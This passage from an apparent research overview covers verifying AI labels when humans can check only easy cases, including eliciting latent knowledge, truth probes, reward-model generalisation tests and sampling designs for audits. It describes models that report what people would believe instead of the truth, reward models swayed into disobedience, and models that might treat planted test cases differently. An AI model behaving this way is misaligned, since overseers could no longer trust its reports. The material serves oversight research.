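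Another approach is to look for features in which easy and hard cases look alike, but this can hide the problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that the usual guarantees for such methods ignore information lost in creating the features. In the earlier example, where a technical check applied only to hard problems, dropping the check would make the two groups look more alike but would also remove the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

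### Relying on a pretrained model

A model trained only on easy cases will still produce answers for hard ones. Those answers depend on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of its design and earlier training to favor some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that networks extrapolate better when their architecture and features already contain the nonlinearities the task requires.

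A large pretrained model may have a much more useful bias because its training data includes many difficult problems with their solutions. A case unlike anything in the trusted subset can still resemble that training data.

The owner can use an assumed limit on such a model's error rate to calculate a range for the weak labels' accuracy. Suppose the strong model disagrees with the weak labels on 40% of hard cases. If the owner assumes that the strong model is wrong on at most 20% of hard cases, the weak labels must be wrong on between 20% and 60% of them. The weak labels' accuracy on the whole pool is then between 78.5% and 90.5%. If the strong model could be wrong on up to 40% of hard cases, the range widens to between 72.5% and 96.5%.

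The 20% is hard to justify. The owner could train the model on level 1 cases and test it on level 2, which would show how well it handles a small step up in difficulty. But a good result might not extend to level 5, especially if level 5 needs knowledge absent from pretraining. Agreement between several strong models is also weak evidence if they learned from much the same text and make the same mistakes. Easy labels can't show whether a model has learned to give true answers or answers that people would believe, because on easy cases these are usually the same.

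## Telling truth from human approval when humans can verify only easy cases

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get true answers from a model when labels on easy cases can't distinguish them from answers that people would believe. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't report.

### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. A predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake that looks perfect on camera. The predictor has to take the swap into account to get the video right, so it contains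 the information people need.

An obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on cases simple enough for them to label correctly and hope it stays truthful on the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* works out what happened from the predictor's internal state and puts it in human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude.

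| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | Yes | In the room | In the room |
| Clumsy theft on camera | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| Swap for a perfect fake | No | Gone | In the room |

The argument has five premises:

1. The predictor's internal state contains the information about what really happens.
2. People can give reliable labels only for cases where they can tell what happened.
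3. In those cases, what a person would conclude is true.
4. Both reporters therefore give the same answers on every labeled case, so their training loss is the same.
5. In some other cases people would be fooled, and there the two reporters disagree.

The labels therefore don't determine which reporter the model learns, and the outcome depends on the inductive bias of training. This is the same lack of identification as in the previous section, except that here people would find the wrong answers convincing.

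The first premise is the most debatable. A predictor might represent the world in a way that doesn't map simply onto human concepts, and it could then be unclear which facts that representation includes. Christiano and colleagues limit their claim to plain questions about the world, such as where the diamond is, and to cases where predicting the video correctly would be nearly impossible without the relevant fact.

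The third premise is optimistic about the people doing the labeling. If 10 of 1,000 trusted labels contain a typical human mistake, the human simulator matches all 1,000 and the direct translator only 990, so training would favor the simulator. Ten correct labels on cases that fool people would instead favor the translator. A person could produce such labels by secretly tampering with the vault and then labeling what they had done. But a reporter that simulates an extremely careful person, who checks for every trick people could think of, would also get these cases right, and it would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues think AI assistants that improve human understanding would run into the same problem, because the predictor may learn some facts much more easily than people and their assistants can.

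### Simplicity, speed and consistency

If the labels don't favor the direct translator, something else about training might. Christiano and colleagues consider several possibilities and, for each one, look for a scenario where it fails.

The translator may be simpler, because it only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's state, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But that model has a fixed size, while translation could get more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours. In a language model, the simulator may also add little complexity, because predicting human text already requires a good model of what people would say.

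The translator may be faster because it can reuse the predictor's reasoning. This advantage disappears if human-style reasoning is quick on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection less serious than their others, because a carefully chosen dataset might make the simulator slower than the translator.

Consistency checks use information that single labels don't provide. If tampering occurs in two nearly identical cases but is visible in only one, a human simulator would report it only in that one, which looks suspicious when someone compares the answers. The objection is that a reporter could learn to give answers that pass every check people know how to apply. Christiano and colleagues say this objection is far from watertight, and that some check might still give the translator a large advantage.

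The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a simulator's answers depend only on what people can observe. A bad reporter could still earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

All of these objections are worst-case arguments, in which a single plausible scenario is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that easy labels alone would produce an honest reporter, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. They don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator, so experiments are needed to show what happens in trained models.

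### Looking for truth inside the model

Truth might be so prominent among a model's internal features that a search could find it without any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for this called *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no," and trains a linear probe on the model's internal states to give each text a probability of being true. With $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two probabilities, the loss for one question is

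$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. CCS often worked well with very few examples, which suggests that the feature it identifies is easy to find.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so this probe gets a perfect score without tracking truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could represent the property.

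Their experiments show that similar things happen. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive, and added to each prompt a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS and two other unsupervised methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. However, the prompt also said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler test, Alice's earlier answers were wrong only when a text was about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answer as Alice on new texts about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting points.

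A probe trained on true labels did well in all of these experiments. But in the movie test, Alice was wrong about half the time, so the labels could separate her opinion from the truth. Labels on easy cases can't separate human opinion from the truth if people are right about all of those cases.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model contains so few truth-like features that someone could list them and pick the right one. Representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be consistent enough to pass the checks.

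### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They used 12 datasets and eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters.

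They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name. The probes could have learned to detect either the right answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two differ only in prompts with Bob's name.

The best probe trained on easy cases had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between the other two. Recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on a model's later layers sometimes tracked its output instead of the truth.

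Adding unlabeled hard questions to the easy training questions reduced CCS's recovery of the gap from 54% to 15%. For a simpler unsupervised method, recovery fell from 54% to 36%.

These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the vault problem in two ways. First, Bob gets many easy questions wrong, so a probe for his opinion would not fit the training labels, whereas a probe for ordinary human opinion would fit them perfectly. Second, Mallen and colleagues finetuned the models on correct answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts, which probably strengthened the feature the probes were meant to find. Nobody could provide such answers for questions beyond human ability.

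### Wind tunnels for reward models

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare tests of this kind to wind tunnels, where engineers test aircraft parts before flight. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets for reward models, which here choose the response that better follows an instruction. In some pairs, the test tasks were harder than the training tasks or covered a different subject. Others were designed to expose a particular mistake.

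A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model did well on the first group of tests. After training on Python problems, it judged US history answers with 84% accuracy, and after training on easy visual puzzles, it judged much harder ones with about 75% accuracy. But the second group of tests suggests that the model had not learned what it means to follow an instruction. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response if the prompt offered \$100 for disobeying, and they favored common human misconceptions over accurate answers.

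The trained model's choices agreed with the instruction-following labels 66% of the time. They agreed 70% of the time with a much cruder rule, which picks the response to which the original model assigns higher probability. Clymer and colleagues suggest that training draws out features that are common in pretraining data, such as sounding like an agreeable person, though they call their evidence weak. Larger models generalized better between subjects and difficulty levels, but not on the tests designed to expose mistakes.

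Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark. The best of seven methods, which uses the average difference between the model's internal states for good and bad responses, was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15. Standard finetuning was more accurate than this method on data like its training data (94% against 86%) but less accurate on the new data, so accuracy on easy cases was a poor guide to which method to use. The pairs were chosen partly because standard finetuning failed on them, so we can't use the 6 out of 15 to estimate how often methods would fail on ordinary tasks.

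### Three added difficulties

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods on hard data that is less convenient than a standard benchmark. Each method could use labeled examples of an easy task, unlabeled examples of a hard one, and a pretrained language model. The researchers used the true labels of the hard examples only for scoring. Their easy-to-hard probe learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. Other methods, including CCS and *bootstrapped prompting*, used only the hard data. In bootstrapped prompting, a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier answers.

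The first hard task was to pick which of two solutions to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which a professor gave an answer that matched one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. They think the professor's opinion did more harm because it is more prominent inside the model.

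A drop in accuracy of only 10 points can mean that a method often defers to the professor. A method that would be 80% accurate on its own falls to 70% if it follows the professor on a third of the problems, because the professor is right half the time.

In a second test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Except for some ensembles of probes, every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This was true even of the easy-to-hard probe, so true labels about numbers were not enough to make it track the accuracy of political statements.

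**Unbalanced data.** The second difficulty was unlabeled training data made up almost entirely of one class. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and the unlabeled data was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe data, no method had an AUC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. That probe never used the unlabeled data, so the class balance couldn't affect it. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

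One reason to expect unbalanced data to hurt CCS is that, before training, CCS takes each text's internal state and subtracts the average for texts with the same ending, "yes" or "no." If every claim in the pool is correct, "yes" is always true and "no" is always false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between truth and falsehood. On mathematics problems, CCS did get worse when all the solutions were correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when all of them were wrong, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

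A method could also score above chance on the command sequences by picking up differences in style, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

**Questions with no factual answer.** For the third difficulty, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. They measured this by

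$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(\text{math scores})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{all scores})},$$

with both kinds of claim weighted equally. It is 50% if the two kinds have the same distribution of scores, and approaches 100% if the political scores all lie close to the average mathematics score. Every method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If both kinds have the same average score, a figure below 60% means that the political scores are at least 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. An owner who kept only confident labels would therefore keep many that have no correct answer. This dataset is the least realistic of the three, and some methods partly separated the claims by which dataset they came from.

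### Combining easy labels with unlabeled hard cases

An easy-to-hard probe may learn something that doesn't apply to the hard task, while an unsupervised probe may find the wrong feature of the hard task. Combining the two methods could in principle solve both problems. Canavan and colleagues tried adding the CCS loss on hard data to an ordinary supervised loss on easy data. They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy labels, or flipped probes that disagreed with the majority.

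The gains were partial and unreliable. Only ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's internal states tracked factual accuracy better than political leaning. But on the mixture of mathematics and politics, a version of these ensembles weighted by easy labels was less accurate on the mathematics than the better methods. No combination did well on all three difficulties. The study did not test finetuning, weak-to-strong methods, or models that deliberately hide what they know, so other approaches could do better or worse.

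*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests describing the evaluator to the model. Each training prompt says how good or biased the feedback is, and after training the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged users' answers to one-digit addition problems and earned a reward for agreeing with wrong ones. The prompts stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When told that the evaluator couldn't be swayed, the model wrongly agreed on 21.6% of problems, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. But three of the nine runs failed to improve.

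This demonstration is small, and its rewards were more informative than easy labels would be. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points and rejecting it earned 1, so with some evaluators the truthful answer earned more. In a second experiment, on politically slanted articles, the method raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% the original model scored before any training on slanted text.

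### Failures that nobody would notice

An owner who uses one of these methods on cases that people truly cannot check has no labels there to reveal a failure. Good results on standard benchmarks can be misleading because those benchmarks lack the difficulties above. For example, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a chat assistant without human labels that outperformed one trained similarly with them. The result is impressive, but it comes from tasks on which people can also give useful labels.

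Human review could even favor the wrong model. Suppose people would reach a false conclusion on 600 of the 3,000 hard cases in the running example. Reviewers would approve all 3,000 answers from a human simulator but only 2,400 from a perfectly truthful model. They would rate the simulator 100% accurate and the truthful model 80% accurate, when the true figures are the reverse.

Like the earlier experiments on easy-to-hard training, tests for such failures need known answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed using tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists can't. The non-specialists stand in for humanity, and the specialists supply the trusted labels. In their first experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people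 without it.

A researcher could use the same design to imitate the vault problem closely, by training a reporter only on questions that non-specialists get right and testing it on questions they get wrong. A reporter that had learned to simulate non-specialists would fail the test.

But a reporter that simulates specialists would pass the test and could still fail on questions that specialists get wrong. This is a realistic possibility because specialists wrote much of the text that models learn from. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their benchmark, where a model could solve every task by imitating human judgment. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. If a professor's random guess can make a method answer wrongly on grade-school mathematics, we have little reason to trust the method on harder questions that experts get wrong.

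Clymer and colleagues also suggest testing on narrow tasks where models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. The right answer is in the text, so a reporter that only imitates people would score worse than one that reports the model's own answer.

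## Choosing which cases to verify

The corrections in the earlier sections use trusted labels that someone has already collected, usually on the cases that were easiest to check. Anyone who hasn't collected labels yet can avoid many of the problems this selection causes by choosing cases at random.

### Why known probabilities replace assumptions

A case's *inclusion probability*, $\pi_i$, is the chance, set by the owner in advance, that the case will be chosen for trusted labeling. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the lottery picks case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g_i$ be 1 if its weak label is right. The estimated accuracy of the weak labels is

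$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\, g_i.$$

Since $\xi_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, each term averages out to $g_i$, and the estimate averages out to the true accuracy. This holds without any assumption about difficulty, as long as the owner knows every $\pi_i$, none is zero, and checkers resolve every chosen case.

The formula is the same as for the importance weights, but the owner no longer has to estimate each case's chance of being checked. In the earlier hidden-difficulty example, half of the hard cases were stubborn, but only 5 of the 50 that checkers settled were. If the owner instead draws 50 hard cases at random and gets all of them resolved, about 25 will be stubborn, even though nobody recorded which ones they are. The prostate cancer trial that offered biopsies regardless of test results avoided selection by doctors in a similar way.

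### Stratified and two-phase samples

In a *simple random sample*, every case has the same inclusion probability. If the owner draws 1,000 cases this way, about 300 will be hard, and the estimated accuracy will have a standard error of 1.14 points.

A *stratified sample* divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number from each. If group $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the pool, has standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and gets $n_j$ labels, the variance of the estimate is about

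$$\sum_j \frac{p_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}{n_j}.$$

One more label in group $j$ lowers this by about $p_j^2\sigma_j^2/n_j^2$. If that reduction were larger for hard cases than for easy ones, the owner could improve the estimate by moving a label from the easy group to the hard one. At the best allocation the two reductions are equal, so $n_j$ is proportional to $p_j\sigma_j$. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

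In the running example, $p_j\sigma_j$ is $0.7\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} = 0.153$ for easy cases and $0.3\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40} = 0.147$ for hard ones. The easy cases should therefore get about 509 of the 1,000 labels and the hard cases 491.

| How the owner chooses 1,000 cases | Easy | Hard | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers' preference, weighted afterward | 950 | 50 | 2.1 |
| Simple random sample | about 700 | about 300 | 1.14 |
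| Stratified, in proportion to the pool | 700 | 300 | 1.03 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 509 | 491 | 0.95 |

A simple random sample would need about 1,460 labels to match the last row. (The first row also assumes that the checked hard cases are typical.)

Labels for hard cases usually cost more. If a label in group $j$ costs $c_j$, the owner should compare the improvement per dollar, which makes $n_j$ proportional to $p_j\sigma_j/\sqrt{c_j}$. When a hard label costs ten times as much as an easy one, about 77% of the labels should go to easy cases. The owner could then buy 1,339 easy and 408 hard labels for the price of 509 easy and 491 hard ones, and the standard error would fall from 0.95 to 0.84 points.

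The best allocation also depends on what the owner wants to know. To decide whether the weak labels on hard cases are good enough for training, the owner needs to estimate their accuracy only on those cases. The standard error of that estimate is 2.8 points with 300 verified hard cases and 2.2 with 491, and would be lowest if the owner verified only hard cases.

In a *two-phase sample*, the owner first collects weak labels for the whole pool and then uses them to decide which cases to verify. In the running example, weak labels on hard cases are much less reliable when they mark an answer as right than when they mark it as wrong. Splitting the easy and hard groups by weak label gives four groups, and applying Neyman allocation to them lowers the standard error to 0.88 points.

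Neyman allocation uses the error rates the owner is trying to learn, so the owner first estimates them from a small pilot sample. Rough estimates are enough, since an even split between easy and hard cases does almost exactly as well as the best allocation here.

### Using weak labels safely

Random selection lets the owner use weak labels without assuming anything about their mistakes. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed this idea for social scientists who label documents with language models. Their method, *design-based supervised learning*, fits a model $\hat m$ that predicts the true label from the weak label and other features. It then gives every case a corrected value:

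$$\tilde Y_i = \hat m_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat m_i).$$

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but the probabilities are known, so the results are right in large samples even if $\hat m$ is badly wrong. Researchers can use the corrected values in a regression as well as in an average, but they don't make sense as labels for single cases. For example, suppose $\hat m$ gives every hard answer a 26% chance of being right, and the owner verifies 491 of the 3,000. A verified right answer gets a value of 4.78, a verified wrong one gets −1.33 and an unverified one gets 0.26. Their average is still the correct share of right answers.

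Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on 18 datasets. In one, a language model detected misinformation with 78% accuracy. Estimates of the share of misinformation based on its labels alone were off by 9 points, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 randomly chosen expert labels, design-based supervised learning had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. When the model was only 57% accurate at detecting toxic text, the typical error was 4.9 points with its labels and 5.0 without them. So the random sample removes the bias, but weak labels improve precision only if they are reasonably good.

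Egami and colleagues took the probabilities as given. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses a model's uncertainty about each case to set the probability of choosing it. The best rule makes $\pi_i$ proportional to the typical size of the model's error on cases like case $i$, which is Neyman allocation applied to individual cases. When every $\pi_i$ is equal, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, it sometimes needed over 80% fewer labels than standard methods that don't use a model.

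However, a model's confident predictions can be wrong. Suppose it gives 600 cases almost no chance of having a wrong weak label, so each has an inclusion probability of 0.5%, but all 600 weak labels are wrong. The lottery would pick about three of them, each standing for 200 cases. The 600 cases alone would add 3.5 points to the standard error. In one audit out of 20, the lottery would pick none of them, and the estimate would not show that these errors had been missed.

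Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the model's probabilities with equal probabilities for all cases. With 1,000 labels for 10,000 cases, an even mixture gives every case at least a 5% chance of being labeled, so no label stands for more than 20 cases. The 600 cases would then contribute 1.1 points instead of 3.5.

The best mixture of uncertainty-based and equal sampling depends on how good the uncertainty scores are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimates approval of a presidential candidate from a post-election survey, using a model trained on little data. Sampling by the model's uncertainty was less precise than sampling everyone with equal probability. The paper's method, which did better than both, estimates where the model makes errors and picks the mixture with the lowest expected variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. In large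 samples it is never worse than equal sampling, provided the estimate of the best mixture is accurate.

### Auditing models with their own confidence

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated the accuracy of language models from stratified samples. They asked each model how confident it was in each answer and grouped the answers by confidence. The models were often overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because they used confidence only to form the groups.

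They simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which it was 80.5% accurate. With 200 verified answers, the typical error was 2.46 points when each group's share of the audit matched its share of the answers, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. A simple random sample would give about 2.8. Splitting the audit equally among the groups gave 4.56 points, because most answers fell into one or two groups. An equal split worked well in the running example only because hard cases were common and unpredictable.

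The alternative is to spend the human labels on measuring a judge's error rates, let the judge grade everything, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the target model's accuracy is $\theta$, and the judge has sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and $J = s + c - 1$, the number of labels that a simple random audit needs, divided by the number the judge needs, is at best

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{\big[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{c(1-c)}\,\big]^2}.$$

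The judge saves labels only if $\eta$ is above 1. In the running example, $\eta$ is 0.95 for the weak labels, so the owner would do slightly better to ignore them and count right answers in a random sample.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but $\eta$ was 0.25, so using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as a random audit.

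Judges also cost money to run, so a judge is the cheaper option only when a human label costs more than some break-even price. That price was about \$0.09 in the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, and between \$0.34 and \$21.55 in the other five. These figures favor the judge because they leave out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure its error rates. They also apply only to the Rogan-Gladen correction. A judge that doesn't save money under that correction can still improve a random audit if its verdicts supplement the human labels, as in prediction-powered inference.

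### Auditing AI labels for missed cases

A random sample may contain few of the mistakes that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examines 35,618 job postings that a language model had labeled as remote or not. According to the employers, 13.4% of the jobs were remote, and the model missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses.

The usual check would not find the remote jobs the model missed, because it covers only postings the model labeled remote, about 95% of which were. The missed jobs tended to be better paid, and their long postings often mentioned remote work only once. A regression on the model's labels therefore estimated the pay advantage of remote jobs at about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction.

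Farahat designed an audit to measure both kinds of mistake:

1. Divide the postings into ten groups by how likely the model is to label such jobs remote, then split each group by the label it gave.
2. Verify a pilot sample of 150 to 300 postings, with at least two from each of the 20 strata.
3. Choose a second sample by Neyman allocation. If the pilot found no mistakes among $n$ postings in a stratum, assume an error rate of $3/n$ there instead of zero, since zero would mean hardly looking there again.
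4. Weight each verified posting by its overall chance of inclusion across both samples.

Readers don't see the salary, because it could influence their judgment. When a person read postings with the salary visible, their labels changed with pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden, but the difference was not conclusive.

Even so, a single verified posting could represent 300 others. Labeling more postings with the model doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small audit.

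### Following up cases that checkers can't settle

The guarantees above fail if checkers give up on some of the chosen cases. Survey researchers have the same problem when people don't answer. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1946, excerpted in 2004) proposed sending interviewers to a random fraction of the people who didn't reply to a mail survey.

An owner can do this with unsettled cases by putting much more effort into a random fraction of them. Depending on the case, that could mean a panel of experts, AI-assisted review, a formal proof or waiting for the outcome.

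Suppose the owner draws 500 easy cases and 500 hard ones. Ordinary checking settles all the easy cases and 300 of the hard ones, and the weak labels are right on 230 of those 300. The owner then picks 40 of the 200 unsettled cases at random, resolves all 40, and finds that the weak labels are right on 14.

| Hard cases in the sample | Number | Weak labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by ordinary checking | 300 | 230 |
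| Unsettled, estimated from the follow-up | 200 | 14 × 5 = 70 |
| Total | 500 | 300 (60%) |

Each followed-up case represents five cases. The estimate for hard cases is 60%, which gives 84.5% for the pool. Without the follow-up, the estimates would be 77% for hard cases and 89.5% for the pool. The standard error for the pool is about 1.25 points, compared with 0.95 if the owner had resolved all 200.

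The follow-up cases have to be chosen at random too. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018) describes how survey staff who can contact anyone may go after "quick wins", people similar to those who have already answered. Checkers could likewise pick the 40 cases that looked most promising. They could also introduce bias by stopping work on a case as soon as the panel agrees with the weak label but continuing when it disagrees.

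Sometimes a case that wasn't selected for follow-up gets resolved anyway, for example because its outcome becomes known. Thompson and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate would leave out such late answers, because the followed-up cases already represent them. Survey managers dislike discarding data, so the US Census Bureau includes these answers and selects its follow-up sample late enough that few arrive afterward.

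Putting more effort into a trusted label doesn't guarantee that it's correct. If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong at random, weak labels that are right 84.5% of the time will appear right only 81% of the time. Asking the same AI reviewer repeatedly adds little. A panel that relies on a model similar to the weak labeler may make the same mistakes, which would make the weak labels look better than they are.

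### Cases that no effort resolves

Surveys rarely reach everyone, even with intensive follow-up. *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents* (Rao, 1986) considers surveys with a "hard core" of people who never respond. Statistics Canada limited telephone follow-up to a random 75% of nonrespondents in one round of a social survey and 50% in another. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) simulates this approach with response rates like the survey's, where only about 56% of people answered even with full follow-up. When an unrecorded trait, such as being busy, affected both people's answers and whether they responded, the estimates were biased even with full follow-up. Calling only a random fraction of nonrespondents didn't noticeably increase the bias, provided that the weights accounted for the subsampling.

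A random follow-up does show how many cases remain unresolved. Suppose the owner resolves only 30 of the 40 cases, and the weak labels are right on 12. The other 10 represent 50 of the 500 hard cases, or 3% of the whole pool. If the weak labels are wrong on all 50, their accuracy on the pool is 83.9%; if they are right on all 50, it is 86.9%. Sampling error widens this 3-point range somewhat, but the range was 30 points when no hard case had a trusted label.

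The owner's 85% threshold for training lies inside this range, so the remaining gap can still affect a decision. A larger sample would make the ends of the range more precise but would not bring them closer together.

Farahat could not resolve many cases because about half of the postings the model seemed to miss had no information about where the work was done. He reports two estimates, one that uses the employer's answer for these postings and one that counts them as not remote. Both are plausible, but they are not worst-case limits, because the true mix of remote and non-remote jobs among these postings could differ from both.

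The calculation also assumes that checkers know which cases they haven't resolved. If an answer fools them, as the fake diamond in the vault would, they record a wrong trusted label and don't ask for a follow-up. Choosing cases at random doesn't prevent this error.

### Planted problems

A *planted problem* is a case whose answer the owner already knows because of how someone made or chose the case. For example, the owner can insert a bug into a working program, break one step of a machine-checked proof, or ask for a forecast of an event whose outcome hasn't been published. The answer is reliable even if nobody could work it out from the case alone.

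The owner can use planted problems to test the checkers as well as the weak labels. If someone hides 100 subtle mistakes among the cases for review and checkers confidently approve 15 of them, some of the trusted labels on real cases are probably wrong too. An ordinary sample of trusted labels can't reveal these errors.

But planted problems don't come from the pool by lottery, so they have no inclusion probabilities. Using them to estimate error rates on real cases means assuming that the weak labeler or the checkers do equally well on both, and there are several reasons to doubt this:

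- People plant the mistakes they can think of. A bug that someone inserts in ten minutes may be easier to find than one that comes from a misunderstanding of the whole program.
- Planted cases may differ in style from real ones, as the official solutions used to test the proof filter may have done.
- Some hard cases have no planted equivalent. It is easy to break a proof, but much harder to write a policy memo whose long-term effects are already known.
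- If a labeler or model recognizes planted cases, it may handle them differently.

The owner can test for some of these differences by planting problems of a kind that checkers can settle. The owner then compares the weak labels' error rate on them with the rate in a random sample of real cases. If the rates differ a lot, planted problems are a poor guide to the unresolved cases too. If the rates agree, the owner still has to assume that the agreement extends to cases nobody can settle.

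That assumption matters less when few cases are unresolved. Suppose the weak labels are right on 30% of planted problems that resemble the unresolved cases. Using that figure for the unresolved 3% of the pool gives an overall estimate of 84.8%. If the 30% figure were wrong by 30 points, the estimate would change by 0.9 points. If planted problems had to represent all the hard cases, the same error would change the estimate by 9 points.
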